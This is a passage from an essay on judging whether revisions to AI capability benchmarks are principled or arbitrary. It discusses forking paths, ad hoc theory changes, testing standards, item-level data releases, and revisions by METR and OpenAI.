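It therefore seems best to apply the same standard of evidence whether a revision raises or lowers an estimate, and to add any extra caution when setting the cut-off and timing decisions. A company could strengthen its precautions as soon as a credible revision raises an estimate, but wait for independent confirmation before relaxing them when a revision lowers it. If confirmation takes a month, the company keeps unnecessary precautions for that month when the lower estimate is correct, but a mistaken one does no harm in the meantime.

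## Telling principled revisions from arbitrary ones

Evaluators who apply the same standard of evidence to upward and downward revisions must still decide what counts as good evidence. They usually have several defensible methods to choose from, and an evaluator who wants a particular result can often find a respectable reason to use the method that gives it. This can happen without the evaluator intending to mislead anyone.

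### Forking paths

In *The garden of forking paths*, Gelman and Loken (2013) explain how honest researchers end up with unreliable results. These researchers choose their analysis after seeing the data, and would have made a different, equally reasonable choice if the data had come out differently. Critics often suspect them of "fishing", or running many analyses and reporting the best one, but Gelman and Loken mostly believe them when they say they ran only one.

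Suppose an evaluator has two methods for estimating a time horizon. Both are right on average, but each has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 20%. If the evaluator runs both and reports the lower figure, the reported horizon will be about 11% too low on average. If the evaluator instead runs the first method and switches to the second only when the first result looks too high (here, above the true value), the reported horizon will still be about 8% too low on average. This happens even though the evaluator never picks between two results and can give a sound reason for every switch, because each method has known weaknesses.

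Gelman and Loken discuss a 2013 study that claimed that among richer men, those with bigger arms were more opposed to redistributing wealth. In the American sample, the result wasn't significant on the questionnaire used in Denmark. The researchers removed two questions that correlated only weakly with the others and got a significant result. Test makers often remove such questions, but these two also expressed the idea of European-style market intervention most clearly, so removing them changed what the questionnaire measured. In the Argentine sample, the whole questionnaire was noisy, and the researchers pointed out that their results were consistent despite the noise. Each response is reasonable by itself, but noise led them to revise the questionnaire in one country and made their finding look stronger in another.

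Gelman and Loken add that such choices matter most when effects are small and measurements are noisy. The choice of method will hardly affect whether a 2026 model looks more capable than GPT-4, but it can easily determine whether a model near a threshold falls above or below it.

One remedy is to run every reasonable analysis and publish the whole range of results, which statisticians call a multiverse analysis. METR's note on eleven other curves came close to this. But someone still has to decide which analyses are reasonable, and agreement among five similar methods doesn't make a result more likely to be correct.

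### Ad hoc changes

Philosophers of science have a similar worry about theories, because a scientist can save almost any theory from a failed prediction by adding an assumption. Karl Popper accepted such additions only if they left the theory at least as testable as before, and he called the others ad hoc. Imre Lakatos went further and required a good revision to make new predictions, at least some of which turn out to be true.

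The standard example is the discovery of Neptune. In the 1840s, Uranus was straying from the path that Newton's theory predicted, and astronomers saved the theory by assuming that an unseen planet was pulling on Uranus. They calculated where the planet should be, and observers found it close to that spot in 1846. Mercury's orbit had a similar problem, so astronomers proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. The second proposal was just as testable as the first, which shows that a revision can be principled and still be wrong.

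METR's March correction partly meets Lakatos's standard. If the penalty had inflated strong models' 50% horizons, it should also have distorted weak models' horizons and the 80% horizons, and METR found that it had. Someone who only wanted lower figures for strong models would have had no reason to expect this. The success is modest because the pattern follows largely from the mathematics of the curve. It would be more impressive if the corrected method also better predicted results that METR didn't yet have.

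### What the testing Standards ask

The main guidance for American test makers is *The Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, which associations of education researchers (AERA), psychologists (APA) and measurement specialists (NCME) have published jointly since 1966. *When Should I Update to the New Revision of a Test?*, by Maglione, Rodin and Kjer, quotes its rule on revisions, Standard 4.24 of the 2014 edition. Under this rule, test makers should revise a test when new research, significant changes in the subject it covers or new conditions of use may make the interpretation of its scores less valid, but not because of its age alone. They must watch for such changes, and anyone who keeps using an old version after a new one appears must show that it is just as appropriate for that use.

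A saturated suite meets this condition because evaluators can no longer interpret its scores as an upper bound on ability. PAR's *When should a test be updated or revised* (2021) quotes an International Test Commission guideline that requires publishers to justify revising a test. Accepted reasons include better theories, new diagnostic criteria and user demand. User demand is a poor reason to revise a suite of dangerous tasks, since the users include the companies whose models it tests.

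The Standards set no deadline for switching to a new version of a test. According to Maglione and colleagues, who work for the test publisher Pearson, school psychologists informally allow six months to a year. They can't wait much longer because people's performance on IQ tests rises over time. The average American gain is about a third of a point per year, so someone compared with ten-year-old norms will score roughly 3 points too high. AI changes much faster. If time horizons double every 131 days, they grow almost sevenfold in a year.

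Standard 4.24 covers when test makers should revise a test, but not how to choose between two defensible revisions. Several criteria can help, though each has weaknesses.

### Reasons, rules and predictions

A principled revision has a reason that would hold however the revision changed the scores. If an answer key lists 54 as the answer to 7 × 8, evaluators should correct it no matter which model benefits. Evaluators can check a revision by asking whether they would have made the same change if it had moved the scores in the other direction.

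The weakness of this criterion is that people are good at finding reasons. For example, the two questions in the American sample really did correlate weakly with the others. Evaluators may also look for faults only when a score surprises them. The corrected scores can then be biased even if every fault they correct is real, as happens when auditors check only the tasks a model failed.

Fixing the rule before seeing the new scores prevents this, because the scores can't influence the choice. The US government's evaluators at CAISI, for example, say they committed to their benchmarks in advance. But people find many faults only by reading a model's runs, and a rule written earlier may not cover them. Gelman and Loken themselves don't want researchers to stop looking at data, and say they have often thought of analyses only after seeing the data.

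AI evaluators can get most of the benefit of both approaches. They can develop a revision using existing models and then apply it unchanged to the next model, which usually appears within months. They can also hide information that might influence their decisions. For example, reviewers can judge whether a task is faulty without knowing which models passed it. Particle physicists do something similar when they add a secret number to a result and remove it only after settling on their analysis.

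A third criterion is whether the revised method predicts new data better. This is attractive because it doesn't depend on what anyone hopes to find. Truong, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Measurement Science Roadmap*, make prediction central to measurement and describe three levels of difficulty:

- The easiest is to fill gaps in a table of models and items, which they consider largely solved.
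- A harder task is to predict the difficulty of an item that nobody has attempted. For reading questions in grades 3 to 8, predictions correlated at 0.77 with the measured difficulties.
- The hardest is to predict the answers of a test-taker nobody has observed. When language models imitated programming students, the estimated abilities correlated with the real ones at only about 0.36.

Prediction is weakest at the last two levels, which are the most relevant to a suite that has to add harder tasks and measure models that don't exist yet. Truong, Goodman and colleagues also leave safety evaluation out of their roadmap, because the correct response often depends on context and values. This is less of a problem for capability suites, which can score factual outcomes such as whether a model broke into a simulated network.

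Good prediction within a suite doesn't show what the suite measures. Reynolds illustrates this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Every emerald examined so far has been green, but every one has also been "grue", a made-up property of things that are green if examined before a certain future date and blue otherwise. The evidence fits both descriptions equally well, yet they lead to different predictions about the next emerald examined after that date. Similarly, a model's success on a legal benchmark may show general legal reasoning, or only skill at answering questions about a supplied text. Adding more questions of the same kind can't show which.

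Evaluators should therefore hold out data that differs from the rest in the respect they want to test. To find out whether a cyber suite predicts performance on unfamiliar networks, they should hold out whole types of network, not a random tenth of the tasks. A random tenth could even make a bad suite look good, because if solutions to the whole suite have leaked, a model that has memorized most of them will also pass the held-out tasks, as predicted.

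### Fair comparisons between models and versions

Evaluators should apply a revision to every model. Otherwise they could rescore only the models whose results they doubt, or repair only the tasks that their own model failed. But identical treatment isn't always fair. A harness that discards a model's private reasoning hurts some models more than others, and a model that can't use tools may need different software to attempt the tasks. In such cases it is better to choose each model's treatment by the same rule, such as giving every developer the same number of days to suggest settings.

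An overlap period, in which evaluators report scores from both the old and new versions, lets readers see how the revision changed the scores. It also gives anyone who has tied a decision to the old scores time to adjust. Running both versions can be expensive, and readers may quote whichever one they prefer, so evaluators should say in advance which is the main result. If the old version contains a plain mistake, they have little reason to keep publishing new scores from it, and a single comparison of the old and corrected figures is enough.

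Evaluators should also disclose when a revision changes what an evaluation measures. School exam boards can easily skip this step. When a board revises an exam but keeps its score scale, it assumes that both versions measure the same construct. Center for Assessment's *Re-Envisioning Performance Standards Validation* warns that this assumption is often poorly tested, and that some boards ignore it because they think the change is too small to matter. Disclosing the change takes little effort and doesn't justify a bad revision. It mainly helps people who use the scores, such as a safety team that needs to know when an old cut-off no longer applies.

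### Releasing data item by item

All these criteria are easier to check if outsiders can see how each model did on each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues that evaluators should routinely publish the items, test conditions, models' answers and marks. To show that this is feasible, its authors built OpenEval, an archive of more than 10.7 million answers from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

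One of their examples is a set of about 1,000 simple deduction puzzles. A typical puzzle says that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, then asks what Emily is afraid of. When the researchers grouped the puzzles by how models' results on them varied together, almost every puzzle with the answer "wolf" fell into one group, every "sheep" puzzle into another, and nearly every "mouse" and "cat" puzzle into a third. This pattern, which a total score would not have shown, means that models' results depended partly on which animals they tended to name, perhaps because a wolf is a natural thing to fear.

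Item-level data would also help explain a discrepancy in the roadmap itself. Truong, Goodman and colleagues illustrate the effect of faulty items with GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In their figure, DeepSeek-R1 rises from 80.9% and ninth place out of eleven to 94.6% and second place after about 8.8% of the items are removed. Removal alone could raise its score to at most 88.7% (80.9 divided by 91.2), if the model had failed every removed item, and that would put it seventh in the revised ranking. The revision may also have corrected the marks on the remaining items, or the two scores may come from different runs. Anyone with the marks for each item could check which explanation is right in minutes.

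The main objection to publishing items is that they end up in training data. The position paper replies that developers can filter out items they know about, and that outsiders can investigate leaks more easily when they have the data. It also accepts hold-out sets, access for verified users and release after a fixed delay. To the objection that publishing takes extra work, it replies that evaluators already have the answers and mostly need to convert, check and upload them, although maintaining a shared archive takes continuing effort.

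For dangerous capabilities the first objection is stronger. A good answer to a question about pathogens can be harmful in itself, and a filter on training data doesn't stop a person from reading it. But evaluators can choose how much to release:

| What evaluators release | What outsiders can check | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Marks for each model on each item, with coded item names and human times | the statistical model, the link between versions, the influence of single items | small |
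| Full records of the runs | whether the scoring was right and whether models cheated | reveals many tasks and solutions |
| Items and answer keys | whether items are faulty and what they measure | leaks into training data, and possibly hazardous information |

The first level seems right as a default, with the other two reserved for a few independent reviewers. The first level is enough for a reanalysis such as Fithian's.

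### Three revisions compared

These criteria give different verdicts on three revisions from early 2026.

| Criterion | METR removes its penalty | METR enlarges its suite | OpenAI retires SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reason | yes | yes for the repairs, less clear for the choice of new tasks | yes |
| Rule fixed in advance | no sign of one | no | no sign of one |
| Better prediction | not the reason for the change | not shown | no new score to test |
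| Same treatment for every model | yes | partly, since METR reran 14 of 33 models | yes for the retirement, no for the audit |
| Old and new scores reported | yes | yes, for some models | no |
| Clear about the quantity measured | yes, it stayed the same | partly | yes |
| Item-level data | marks, but not the private tasks | marks, but not the private tasks | public tasks, but no corrected marks |

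Removing the penalty is the most principled of these revisions. METR had not set a rule for it in advance, but that hardly matters because the method contained a clear mistake and METR corrected it for every model.

The larger suite is harder to judge. METR had good reasons to add long tasks and repair faulty ones, and it published both sets of horizons. But it says it chose the new tasks without rigid selection criteria, so nobody can tell which tasks it would have added if the early results had looked different. There is no evidence that METR chose tasks for their effect on the trend. Still, a written plan, such as one to include every task that passed quality checks by a certain date, would have removed the doubt.

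OpenAI had strong grounds for retiring SWE-bench Verified. The weak point was continuity, because readers got no corrected scores to compare with later results.

### Where the criteria conflict

A revision that predicts better can break a trend that people rely on. In METR's tests, a single slope for all models predicted best, but adopting it would cut Claude Opus 4.6's published horizon by 30%. When only the statistical model changes, evaluators can fix most of the break by recalculating every old score from the saved marks. When the tasks change and developers have withdrawn the old models, evaluators can't rescore those models and have to choose between a better measure and a longer record. For a decision about one model's safety, the better measure is usually the right choice. Someone studying the speed of progress may reasonably prefer to keep using the old suite while it still separates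 the models.

Improving prediction can also make a score harder to understand. An analyst who replaces the Rasch model with one that fits more closely can no longer rank AI models by counting passes. Stanford AIMS Lab describes choosing a statistical model as "a choice about what we are willing to assume". A small gain in prediction may not justify a model that gives almost no weight to the few tasks that test a dangerous skill.

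Stanford AIMS Lab describes a fundamental tension between making a benchmark public enough for people to adopt and keeping it private enough that developers can't game it. Releasing old tasks on a schedule helps, but a released task can no longer serve as an anchor, so each release weakens the link to the next version. Evaluators who plan to publish tasks should therefore keep some anchors private for years.

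Evaluators sometimes find a good reason to break a rule they fixed in advance. For example, they may commit to an answer key and then discover that three of its answers are wrong. Keeping the wrong answers would make no sense, but if evaluators can drop the rule whenever they find a good reason, it no longer protects against arbitrary revisions. They can report the original and corrected scores side by side and explain the difference.

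### Whether the criteria are themselves arbitrary

A sceptic could object that the criteria can be as arbitrary as the revisions they are meant to judge. Someone has to choose them and decide how much each one counts, so an evaluator who wants a certain result can stress whichever criteria favour it. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn made a similar point in 1977 about choosing between theories. Scientists broadly agree that a good theory is accurate, consistent, broad, simple and fruitful, but two scientists can accept all five values and choose different theories, because the values are imprecise and often conflict.

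The sceptic is right that no formula settles every case, but the criteria aren't arbitrary in the way a hand-picked method is. Each guards against a particular error that we can describe without knowing whose score will change. Evaluators can adopt the criteria long before a result is disputed, and apply them equally to their own revisions and a competitor's. If a criterion turns out to allow bad revisions, they can change it, much as scientists used early thermometers to build better ones. Even partial agreement is enough to rule out some revisions. Few people would defend one made without a reason and applied to only one model, with the old scores and the data withheld.

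The case for relying on experts is that no list can foresee every fault. For example, a rule that removes every item with a negative correlation would delete good items from a suite that measures two opposed traits. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that judging validity takes knowledge of the subject and theoretical commitments that "no purely statistical procedure can provide". A virologist, for instance, may see at once that a task tests trivia. Fixed rules are also easier to exploit, because a developer who knows exactly what triggers a revision can aim to stay just short of it.

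However, expert judgement gives rise to forking paths. Gelman and Loken write that good scientists can find stories for their results that seem plausible even to themselves, and expertise probably makes the stories more convincing. So it makes sense to use fixed rules for routine matters, such as how many reviewers must agree before a task is removed, and to leave unusual cases to experts. Those experts should not work for the developer whose model is being tested, and they should write down their reasons before they learn how the change affects any score.
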